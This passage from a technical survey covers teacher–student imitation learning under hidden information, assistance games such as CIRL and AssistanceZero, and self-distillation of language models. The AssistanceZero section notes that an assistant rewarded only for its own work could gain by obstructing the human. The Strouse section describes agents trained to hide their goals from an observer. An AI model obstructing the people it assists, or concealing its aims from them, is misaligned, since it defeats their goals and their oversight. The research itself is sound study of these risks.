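An ordinary teacher walked through the maze, and students trained by cloning or DAgger could not copy it. With the penalty and alignment, the teacher walked around the maze instead, and its student reached the target in every test run. If the path crosses the whole maze, it has at least 15 squares, so the teacher gave up at least 7.5 points by going around.

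In the second test, a simulated quadrotor must fly at a set velocity among four pillars. The teacher receives the distance to each pillar, while the student has a forward-facing camera with a limited field of view. In the third test, a robot arm must open a drawer, and the arm can block the camera's view of the handle.

| How the student learned | Quadrotor success | Drawer success |
|---|---|---|
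| Behavioural cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Best of three other published methods | 35% | 63% |
| Shared final layer, teacher ignores student | 38% | 61% |
| Full method | 46% | 88% |

Much of the improvement over cloning came from the shared layer. For the quadrotor, adapting the teacher added 8 percentage points, which is within the variation between the three training runs. The flight paths give better evidence that the teacher changed. Although the teacher did not need the camera, it learned to point it closer to the direction of flight. The angle between the two fell from 63 to 32 degrees, and the average number of pillars in view rose from 2.6 to 3.5.

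Every quadrotor teacher succeeded in more than 98 per cent of flights, so pointing the camera forwards did little harm to the teacher's performance. The method made the teacher easier to copy, but the student still succeeded in only 46 per cent of flights, far behind the teacher.

The results are stronger on the drawer task, where adapting the teacher raised the student's success rate by 27 points over five training runs. The adapted teachers learned to reach for the handle from above or to lower the arm so that the handle stayed visible. They always opened the drawer and earned a higher return than teachers that ignored the student. Messikommer and colleagues suggest that the adapted teachers learned to grasp the handle cleanly instead of making repeated attempts. A teacher that students can copy therefore need not earn a lower return if the task has several good solutions or if ordinary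 training would not have found the best one.

The direct pull on the teacher's actions seems to matter more than the penalty on its reward. Removing the penalty lowered the student's success rate at the drawer from 88 to 74 per cent, while removing the direct pull instead lowered it to 47 per cent, with large differences between runs. The smallest penalty weight tested gave the best result, 95 per cent.

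### Judging the teacher by the student's reward

A student's disagreement with its teacher is an imperfect measure of the reward it loses. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* with Frozen Lake, a grid world in which the agent can cross the ice or walk round it. Each action loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20, and stepping on a patch of weak ice loses 100. Only the teacher knows where the weak patch is, so it crosses safely and earns 10.66 on average. Its student also crosses, but sometimes hits the patch and averages $-26.6$. The student would do best to walk round, which earns 4.

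Under a disagreement penalty, the 100-point loss would never occur in the teacher's training, because an informed teacher doesn't step on weak ice. The teacher would therefore keep crossing unless the penalty were weighted heavily enough to outweigh the 6.66 points it would give up by not crossing. But if the weight is too high, the teacher may abandon routes on which the student would do well despite a few mistakes.

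Warrington and colleagues instead change the teacher in whatever direction raises the student's return. Their algorithm, A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger), repeats these steps:

1. The student acts, sometimes mixed with the teacher early in training, and the program records the true states, the student's histories and the rewards.
2. The program updates the teacher, scoring each action by what the student would go on to earn after taking it.
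3. The student imitates the revised teacher in the recorded situations, as in DAgger.

With parameters $\theta$ for the teacher's policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\psi$ for the student's policy, the second step follows the gradient

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\psi(a\mid b)}\;Q^{\pi_\psi}(a,b)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right].$$

The fraction corrects for the fact that the student, rather than the teacher, chose the recorded actions. $Q^{\pi_\psi}(a,b)$ is the expected return if the student takes action $a$ after the history $b$ and then continues by itself. It depends on the student's history and not on the true state $s$, so the teacher isn't rewarded for using knowledge the student lacks. In Li and colleagues' two-door problem, opening the left door scores 0.5 wherever the tiger is. Listening scores 0.9 once the student has learned to use what it hears, so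 the teacher learns to listen. If the score depended on the true state, opening the safe door would score 1 and the teacher would never listen.

Warrington and colleagues proved that the student reaches the restricted optimum if every update is exact and the networks can represent the required policies. The practical version only estimates $Q$, using recorded episodes and a value function that also takes the true state as input. This estimate can be biased, though they consider the bias small in most environments.

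The A2D experiments used Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, a grid world in which a detour to a button reveals the goal. An informed teacher ignores the button and earns 6. Its student picks one of two possible goals and averages $-54$, the mean of 6 for a right guess and $-114$ for a wrong one. Pressing the button first takes two extra moves and earns 2. Over 20 random seeds, A2D was the only method that reliably found the best student policy in both worlds. Direct reinforcement learning from images did not find a good policy within the same budget of about 400,000 steps. During A2D training, the disagreement between teacher and student rose at first, while the teacher relied on information the student lacked, and then fell almost to zero.

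In a driving test in CARLA, a simulator for autonomous vehicles, a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. A teacher that knows whether the child is there drives at the speed limit when the road is clear. A student that copies it approaches too fast and can brake only after the child appears, which is often too late. For the student to copy it safely, the teacher has to slow down at the truck even when it knows there is no child. A2D took longer to train than imitation of a fixed teacher but earned more reward and avoided the collisions.

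The four problems below show how much full information is worth and how much a student can lose by imitating a teacher that uses it. The second row is another problem from Li and colleagues, in which the agent cannot listen and the left door earns 2 points when it is safe.

| Problem | Informed teacher | Student that copies it | Best copyable teacher and its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors with listening | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
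| Two unequal doors | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

The last column equals the restricted optimum in every row, so the only remaining shortfall is due to missing information. Comparing the student only with the adapted teacher would not reveal this shortfall, because the teacher falls short by the same amount.

### Returning the teacher to the student's level

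Li and colleagues keep the teacher's policy close to the student's by resetting the teacher each round. In the basic form of their method, guided policy optimization, the teacher, which has full information, acts and then takes a small reinforcement learning step to improve its return. The student imitates the updated teacher as well as it can. Finally, the method resets the teacher's policy to match the student's before the next round.

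In the example with unequal doors, the teacher and student both start by choosing at random. Suppose one training step raises the teacher's probability of choosing left to 55 per cent when left is safe and lowers it to 47.5 per cent when right is safe. The first change is larger because the left door's reward is twice as large. The student learns the average, 51.25 per cent, and the teacher restarts from there in both cases. If the steps are small enough, repeated rounds lead both to always choose left, which is the best policy for someone who doesn't know which door is safe.

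The example resembles direct reinforcement learning on the student, and Li and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent under idealised updates. In theory, therefore, having a teacher does not improve the final policy. The advantage is that the teacher handles the noisy trial and error with full information, which leaves the student the easier task of supervised learning.

The practical versions let the teacher stay slightly ahead of the student instead of resetting it completely, and they add some reinforcement learning for the student. On simulated bodies with noisy sensors and no velocity readings, they generally did better than reinforcement learning without a teacher. Methods with a fixed, fully informed teacher did well on only two of the bodies and got worse quickly as the noise increased.

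The method can fail when the student's memory is too weak. In one difficult recall task, the teacher had information that the student had already seen but could not retain. With a loose limit on how much the two could disagree, the teacher's behavior moved too far from the student's for the student to copy it, and ordinary reinforcement learning did better.

### When copying beats learning from reward

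The engineers can also drop the teacher and train the student by reinforcement learning on its own observations. Song and colleagues compared this with imitation of a fully informed expert and found that the better choice depended on how randomly the environment changed.

In their theoretical model, each observation reveals the true state except with a small probability $\delta$, when it may be misleading. If the state changes in a predictable way, evidence from earlier steps remains useful, so the student soon knows almost as much as the expert. Let $L$ be the number of recent observations the student uses, $H$ the length of the episode and $S$ the number of states. If the total reward is at most 1, the imitator's shortfall is at most

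$$O(\delta)+2H\sqrt S\,(8\delta)^{L/2}.$$

With $\delta=0.001$ and 100 states and steps, the second term is about 0.011 for five observations, and each further observation divides it by about 11. The first term, which comes from uncertainty at the start, does not shrink.

Random changes make old evidence less useful. In the extreme case, the state is drawn afresh at every step, so only the current observation helps the student. Song and colleagues proved that any such student's episodes can then differ from the expert's by an amount of the order of $\delta H$, or 0.1 with the same numbers, however much the student remembers. Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it only has to find the action with the best expected reward given the observation, not reproduce the expert's episodes.

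In their tests on three simulated bodies, DAgger earned the highest return on each when movement was deterministic, and it took less computing time than reinforcement learning. The researchers then added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger and overtook it. On the humanoid, a longer window of observations sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

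These results agree with the theory, but it does not explain all of them. By one measure, forgetting older observations hurts a student most on the dog body, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the optimum there. The noise was artificial, and each result averages only five runs.

Randomness cannot be the only factor, because imitation failed badly in the lighthouse corridor and the four-corner grids, where movement is deterministic. It failed there because the student has to search and the expert never does. Song and colleagues studied tasks in which useful evidence arrives without a search, and left active information-gathering to later work. Imitation does well when the student, by acting as the expert would, soon sees enough to determine the expert's next action.

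Engineers can estimate in advance how far a task meets this condition. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) does so for programs that choose which measurement to take next, with a teacher that already knows the answer. Given an observation $x$, a student can agree with the teacher's action $a^\star$ in at most a fraction

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_a P(a^\star=a\mid x)\Big]$$

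of cases. For the three look-alike states of Weihs and colleagues, the ceiling is 60 per cent, the share of the most common one. A larger student network cannot raise it. The researchers estimate the ceiling by checking how often the teacher takes the same action in situations that look similar to the student. This gives no estimate of lost reward, since the ceiling at two equally likely doors is 50 per cent whether the wrong door loses nothing or 100 points.

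Song and colleagues also found a simple way to raise agreement between teacher and student without training them together. They trained experts with different amounts of motor noise, then had students imitate them in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise than this were easier to predict than the expert trained at 0.2, and their students earned more reward, especially on the humanoid. An expert trained to allow for errors in its movements tends to act similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two of those states loses less reward. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no motor noise.

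### Using an expert that no student can match

Sometimes the teacher is fixed, and the student cannot match it. In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call an expert "impossibly good" if it earns more reward than any policy without its information. They set out conditions such an expert must meet for a student to find the best policy available without that information from the expert's advice alone. For experts that don't meet these conditions, they propose ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), which also uses rewards from the environment.

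ELF trains two policies with the student's limited information. The follower imitates the expert, even where this works badly. The explorer learns from reward, with a bonus for reaching situations in which the follower would do well. In the lighthouse corridor, the perfect imitator takes an average of 91 steps from the middle, 66 from square 5, and 10 from square 9, where it can see the end. The bonus would therefore give an explorer a reason to keep walking in one direction, which the expert's advice does not give the follower.

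Walsman and colleagues report that ELF did better than a range of strong alternatives in grid worlds and in ViZDoom, a 3D environment based on a first-person shooter game. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, ELF was among the fixed-teacher methods that did well on only two of the simulated bodies. Li and colleagues point out that ELF's guidance is indirect and may take additional learning to use.

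## An assistant that does not know what the human wants

A student trained by a teacher eventually has to do the task alone. An assistant works beside a person who knows the goal, so it can succeed without repeating anything that person does. If the person is laying a floor, the assistant can put up a wall, as long as it has worked out which house the person wants to build.

The human and the assistant receive the same reward, so comparing their returns can't show whether the assistant has caught up. A more useful test compares the pair's return with what it would be if the assistant knew the goal. When the assistant doesn't know the goal, the best return the pair can achieve depends partly on the human, whose actions can make the goal easier or harder to infer.

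### A game with one reward and one secret

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the situation as a game between a human and a robot. A random draw sets the starting state of the world and a parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities of the draw, but only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both observe the state $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, see each other's choices and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total reward.

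A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may adopt the person's reward function as its own. After watching someone make coffee every morning, it might fetch coffee for itself. In the game, the robot tries from the start to maximize the person's reward, and watching only improves its estimate of what that requires. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes the person performs the task as well as possible, as if no robot were there. In the game, a person may choose a less efficient action because it gives the robot more information.

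Games between players with different information are usually very hard to solve. Here $\theta$ is the only hidden information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game reduces to a partially observable decision problem for a single agent. An optimal pair of policies then needs only the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. Each "action" in the reduced problem is a rule for what the human would do under every possible $\theta$, so three human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$ give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

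### Why a good performance can be a poor lesson

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ points and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

A human who thinks only about the first two items makes staples if $\theta$ is below one half and paperclips if it is above. If a robot expects this and sees the human make two staples, it learns only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average estimate of $\theta$ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

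Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, they earn 1.02 points and the robot's 90 staples add 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the two items earn only 1 point, but the robot concludes that both kinds are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which adds 50 points for a total of 51. The human loses 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.10 through the robot.

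Making one of each is better when $92(1-\theta)<51$ and $92\,\theta<51$, that is, when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$ (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). For these values, the human's best response is to depart from expert performance even when the robot expects it. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the pair earns 69.00 points if the human simply performs well and 69.27 if the human teaches. It would earn 69.28 if the robot knew $\theta$. Teaching closes almost the whole gap, but the gap is small in this example because only about 11 per cent of the possible values of $\theta$ lie in the middle range.

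The researchers also tested teaching on a grid. A simulated human steered the robot for half of each episode, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting point. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching demonstration was the path $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

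Here $\phi(\tau)$ counts the features of the grid along the path, $\phi_\theta$ is the count the robot predicts for someone with preferences $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets the weight of teaching against immediate reward. In the paper's illustrated example, this path visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones.

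Both players were computer programs, so the test doesn't show that people teach this way. Osa and colleagues point out that people may find it easier to perform a task well than to teach a robot optimally, because optimal teaching also requires them to think about how the robot learns.

### When teaching loses nothing

The human in the office gave up a little reward to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which the human can teach without giving up any reward. In the paper's example, two blocks are stacked, and the human and the robot each add one. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct block earns the pair 1 point, and an incorrect block loses them 1.

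A human who wants both blocks at the side has to start there. A human who wants the mixed shape can start in either place, and chooses at random if the robot's response doesn't enter into the decision. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if the human wants the side shape. If the robot's initial belief in the side shape is $b$, its belief after seeing that block is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

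With $b=0.2$, this is only one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. More skill wouldn't help the human, who has already made the best possible move. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a human who wants the side shape cannot get it from this robot. If the human starts on top instead, the robot is sure the goal is the mixed shape and completes that.

The ambiguity disappears if the robot assumes that the human has thought about how the robot will respond. Someone who wants the mixed shape does best to start on top, because that block rules out the side shape. A robot that expects this can conclude from a block at the side that the human wants the side shape. Either goal then yields the full 2 points, as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in any game where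 each goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward.

### Signals that two networks worked out together

Agents can learn the signals through training, so nobody has to design them in advance. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two recurrent networks together: a "principal" that knew the task and an assistant that did not. On a 5 by 5 grid with ten objects of two kinds, collecting an object of the right kind earned both agents 1 point, and collecting one of the wrong kind lost them 1. An episode lasted ten steps, and the agents could communicate only by moving. The rewards were used to train the networks after each episode, but the assistant did not see them while acting.

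In one version, each move by the principal also reduced the score by 0.4 points. The scores below are averages over ten trained pairs, each tested on 100 new layouts.

| Pair | Moving is free | Principal loses points by moving |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With the trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that knows the task | 4.9 | 4.0 |

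The trained assistant closed two thirds of the gap when moving carried no penalty and about 86 per cent when it did. With the penalty, the assistant collected nearly all the reward. It could infer the right kind of object from a single move by the principal, or from the principal's decision to stand still.

Woodward and colleagues then restricted the agents' view to the neighbouring squares. The assistant learned to walk beside the principal until the principal did something informative, and then went off to collect objects by itself. In another experiment, the assistant already knew the target in half the tasks, so the principal had little reason to volunteer information. An uninformed assistant learned to ask for information by stepping into the principal's view. In response, the principal moved until it could see the object, then took one more step towards it only if the assistant should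 collect it.

Ten people later took the principal's place in a version with image observations, each playing 20 games with the assistant and 20 without. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with the assistant, compared with 4.6 for two networks trained together. In 12 per cent of the games, the assistant collected only the wrong kind of fruit. Without those games, the average rose to 4.7, so the assistant coordinated well with people once it had worked out which fruit they wanted. The 4.7 somewhat overstates the assistant's performance, because it excludes games based on their outcome.

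The wrong guesses probably come from habits the two networks developed together. In the experiment with restricted views, the agents tended to make the same first move in every episode, but the direction differed from one training run to the next. An assistant from one run might fail to understand a principal from another, let alone a person. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different principals.

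*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a human and an assistant can learn to coordinate when they train separately. In each round, the human has a preference, which may be new, and acts on it. The assistant sees the action, responds and then learns the reward. If the human has ten possible preferences and each player has five actions, there are $5^{10}\times5^5$ joint policies, or about 30 billion.

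Their algorithms make the search manageable by treating the assistant's policy as a menu with one response for each human action. For every preference, the human picks the best item on the menu. Each added item helps less as the menu grows. Because of these diminishing returns, an efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best joint policy's reward in the long run. The human keeps to one code for long stretches, and the assistant adapts quickly when it changes. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most experts doubt. This is a worst-case limit, and the networks of Woodward and colleagues did much better in their small grid.

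### Guessing a house in Minecraft

These games have few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant share a small Minecraft world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person sees the plan of a house, but the assistant sees only the world and what the person does in it. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

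Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, and because the shared reward also depended on the human's actions, it was hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped. After several adjustments, the best PPO assistant built 7.2 per cent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

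AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result of each move, and in the building game that depends on two things the assistant can't observe: the plan and the human's next action. A recurrent network therefore reads the history $h$ and produces four outputs:

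- the probability of each assistant action;
- the expected future reward;
- a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The search samples human actions from the last output and uses the predicted house to estimate rewards:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h'),$$

where $h'$ is the history after both actions. Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent chance that an empty space should contain stone. Placing stone there earns $0.7-0.3=0.4$ points on average. At 40 per cent it would lose 0.2, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere until the human has revealed more. After each batch of episodes, the network learns to match the search's choices, the rewards it received, the true plans and the actions the human took.

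With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27.0 per cent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the advantage came from what the network had learned.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this approach with two imitation-trained assistants. They cloned the first from 10,000 episodes of a simulated human building alone, with the plan removed from the recordings. They made the second by training the first further to copy a skilled human assistant, trying 540 combinations of settings. The table shows the results with a simulated human that more closely matched real players.

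| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Cloned from solo building | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Trained further on a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The first clone is an example of policy averaging because it predicts a builder's next action averaged over all the houses that fit the current state of the world. The researchers had it act only when one action was clearly the most likely, which seldom happened with so many possible houses. The comparison is less fair to the second clone, which learned from only about nine recorded episodes of a human assistant. AssistanceZero also had the advantage of training with the simulated human used in the test.

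Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the second clone, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order and without knowing which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of the clone at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human assistant at 4.0. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. It learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

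The human assistant could not see the plan either, so missing information does not explain the gap between 3.1 and 4.0, and AssistanceZero had not reached the best performance possible without seeing the plan.

### Asking, waiting and leaving the choice open

Later work has examined when an assistant should act on its guess. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper that watches someone assemble two blocks of particular colours. The helper must come up with possible goals itself instead of choosing from a list. If it waits too long, it saves the person little time, and if it commits too early to the wrong goal, it may have to undo its work.

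*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds the option of asking the user a question. The user and assistant's shared reward is the value of the final result minus the burden of the conversation. Suppose a user has one of two equally likely intentions, and the right result is worth 1 point while the wrong one is worth nothing. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. Asking a question that reliably reveals the intention but takes 0.2 points' worth of the user's effort earns 0.8. If one intention is 90 per cent likely, guessing is better because it earns 0.9 on average. In the experiments, a language model plays the user and is given either the true intention or a hypothetical one.

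An assistant can also help without settling on a goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write code until the programmer has a real decision to make, then stop. The training objective, empowerment, measures how much the person's next action can influence what happens, and is used in place of the unknown reward. The Minecraft assistant similarly dug a foundation, which is useful for many different houses.

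### Revealing or concealing the goal

A shared reward gives the human a reason to be informative. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, varied this incentive directly. An agent called Alice knows the goal $G$, and an agent called Bob has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone, without any model of Bob, to maximise $\mathbb E[r]+\beta\,I(A;G\mid S)$. The added term is the mutual information between her action and the goal, given her state:

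$$I(A;G\mid S)=\mathbb E_{g,s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_g(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_g$ is Alice's policy for goal $g$, and $\pi_0$ is the average of her policies over all goals, weighted by how likely each goal is. The term is the KL divergence between $\pi_g$ and $\pi_0$, averaged over the goals and the states she visits while pursuing them. If $\beta$ is positive, Alice gains by making her goal obvious, and if it is negative, she gains by hiding it.

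In the first test, the goal was in the top left or top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid. If Alice goes left for one goal and right for the other, each step reveals one bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If she goes up for both goals, the step reveals nothing. If she goes up half the time and sideways the other half, the step reveals half a bit on average. All these routes can be equally short, so Alice can reveal or conceal her goal without losing reward.

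Strouse and colleagues trained five Alices of each kind and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported the best Bob in each group. Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to reveal it. With an Alice that had no added term, his time was between the two, closer to the informative case. The results hardly varied for informative Alices but varied widely for secretive ones, which suggests that concealment also made Bob's training less reliable.

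In a second game, hiding her goal slowed Alice down. She could take a key that opened only the correct door, which revealed her goal, or make a detour to a master key that opened both doors. With a negative $\beta$, she learned to take the detour in about half of the training runs. Bob had a shorter path to the doors, and he reached the goal no later than Alice in nearly every episode when she took the direct route, but in much less than half of the episodes when she took the detour.

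The mutual information is an upper limit on what Bob can learn from Alice's actions. If it is zero, no learning method can help him guess the goal from those actions better than chance. A high value does not guarantee success, because Bob may not be able to interpret the signals. An expert with a conflict of interest can still be useful if it can't avoid revealing what it knows, as the fruit task with opposed rewards showed.

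An agent being observed should behave differently from a teacher whose student will replace it. Penalising a teacher for being hard to copy discourages actions that depend on facts the student can't see. But those actions are the most useful to an observer such as Bob, because they reveal the hidden goal.

### Recognising a goal from habits and mistakes

People often act in ways that are neither optimal nor deliberately informative. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who leaves home and walks east. The office and the grocery store are equally far away, and a shortest route to either starts east. A program that assumes optimal behaviour can't tell which is the destination. But this person usually walks to the store through a park to the north. If they started east on one in ten past trips to the store and nine in ten to the office, the odds are 9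 to 1 in favour of the office.

GRAIL learns such habits by imitation. It trains a separate policy on recordings of behaviour for each possible goal, then compares the start of a new path with what each policy would have done. It infers the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error. GRAIL uses the policies to recognise the expert's goal, so it does not matter that they also copy the expert's mistakes.

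Elhadad and colleagues compared GRAIL with GRAQL, a method that learns the best behaviour for each goal by reinforcement learning. They used the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error and is 1 for a perfect result. When a simulated walker consistently preferred one of several equally short routes, GRAIL scored 1 after seeing 20 to 40 per cent of the path, while GRAQL scored about 0.3 to 0.5. When the walker made pointless turns and there were six possible goals, the cloned version of GRAIL scored 0.84 after 30 per cent of the path and GRAQL scored 0.57. When the walker was perfectly efficient, GRAQL did better than the cloned version, scoring 0.87 against 0.79 in the same setting.

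GRAIL's problem was easy in one respect, because the simulated mistakes were of the same kind in training and testing. GRAIL also needs recordings labelled with the right goal and a separate policy for each goal. That is feasible for six destinations but impossible for $10^{400}$ houses. AssistanceZero handles that many by predicting the goal block by block.

### If the assistant misjudges the human

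A common objection to assistance games is that the assistant's inferences are only as good as its assumptions about people. A robot that expects people to teach it may infer a message from an action that wasn't meant to convey one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more readily to what people do, even if its assumptions are inaccurate, and that this gives people more control over the outcome.

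Their example shows both sides of this. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the person wanting the side shape, and that this matches how often people want it. The average scores are then as follows.

| Robot | Human simply builds | Human signals the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expects simple building | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expects signals | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The robot that expects signals does worse with a human who doesn't send any. Without signals, half of the people who want the mixed shape happen to start at the side, and the robot then completes the wrong shape. But people can learn to avoid this by starting on top. With the other robot, someone who wants the side shape fails however well they understand the robot. The reply is therefore stronger for regular users, who have time to learn the signals, than for someone who uses the robot once.

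A robot can also learn less when it expects too much skill from the human. In the grid experiments of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot lost the least reward when it assumed that the human was somewhat error-prone. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfection, it could not tell which of the many preferences with the same best path was right, even if the human was willing to teach it.

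Laidlaw and colleagues tested the objection by training assistants with eight different models of a human builder. Two of the models, trained by reinforcement learning alone, finished houses much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. The assistants trained with them did worst across the simulated humans. Models cloned from 18 recorded sessions predicted people well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. After 20 minutes they had completed at most 71 per cent of a house, compared with 95 per cent for people. The best assistants were trained with models that combined cloning with search, and the model chosen for the main tests completed 91 per cent. A modest amount of human data was therefore enough to correct the worst assumptions in this game, although it came from only five people.

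### Several people with different goals

The basic game has one human and one $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing objectives only as a possible extension. They compare the problem to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested people to reveal what they want.

People may no longer gain by being informative when the robot serves more than one of them. Suppose the robot in the office serves two people whose values of $\theta$ are 0.6 and 0.4, and acts on the average of what they tell it. If both are honest, the average is 0.5, and the robot makes 50 of each item, which is worth 50 points to each person. If the first person claims a $\theta$ of 1, the average becomes 0.7 and the robot makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 54 points to the first person, a gain of 4, and 36 to the second, a loss of 14. The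 second person can bring the average back to 0.5 by claiming a $\theta$ of 0, but then the robot has learned nothing reliable from either person.

The guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cover preferences that change from round to round, which could include people who take turns with an assistant and use the same signals. They do not cover people who want different things from the same action. In that case, designers have to decide how to weigh one person's reward against another's before the assistant has a well-defined goal to infer.

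## A language model taught by a copy of itself that has seen the answer

The humans and assistants in these games differed in skill as well as knowledge, as did most of the experts and novices discussed earlier. A language model can play both parts, which removes the difference in skill. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities depend on the prompt. The model acts as the teacher when the prompt contains a maths problem and its worked solution, and as the student when the prompt contains only the problem.

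Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review a training method based on this arrangement, on-policy self-distillation. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2026, and by August the field had grown to more than two hundred papers. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student reads the problem and writes an attempt, of at most 1,024 tokens in the original version.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to reason independently. It writes nothing. For each position in the student's attempt, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
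3. The program compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student to bring it closer to the teacher. The teacher keeps the model's original weights.

If $p$ is the student's distribution at one position and $q$ the teacher's, the loss there is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. The update raises the student's score for tokens the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and lowers it for the others.

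This is on-policy imitation, like DAgger, except that the teacher scores about 150,000 possible tokens at every position, whereas DAgger's expert gives one action per situation. Reinforcement learning on maths problems usually provides only one number per attempt, based on whether the final answer is right.

The two copies often differ in more than the information they have. Most of these experiments use Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or switch to a thinking mode, in which they write out a long exploration first. The teacher usually runs in thinking mode while the student answers directly, so their predictions differ even if the teacher has no reference solution.

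### How a worked solution differs from a hidden goal

A reference solution, like the rewarded corner in the two rooms, stays fixed for the whole attempt, and only the teacher can act on it. But a novice can't work out the right corner from anything in the rooms, whereas a maths problem determines its answer. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) point out in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that a sufficiently capable student could work out from the problem what the teacher learns from the solution. The restricted optimum is therefore a perfect score, and a student that falls short of it lacks ability rather than information.

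Many problems have several correct solutions, and no student can work out from the problem which one is in the teacher's prompt as the reference. The choice of reference affects the teacher's next token but not the reward.

### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

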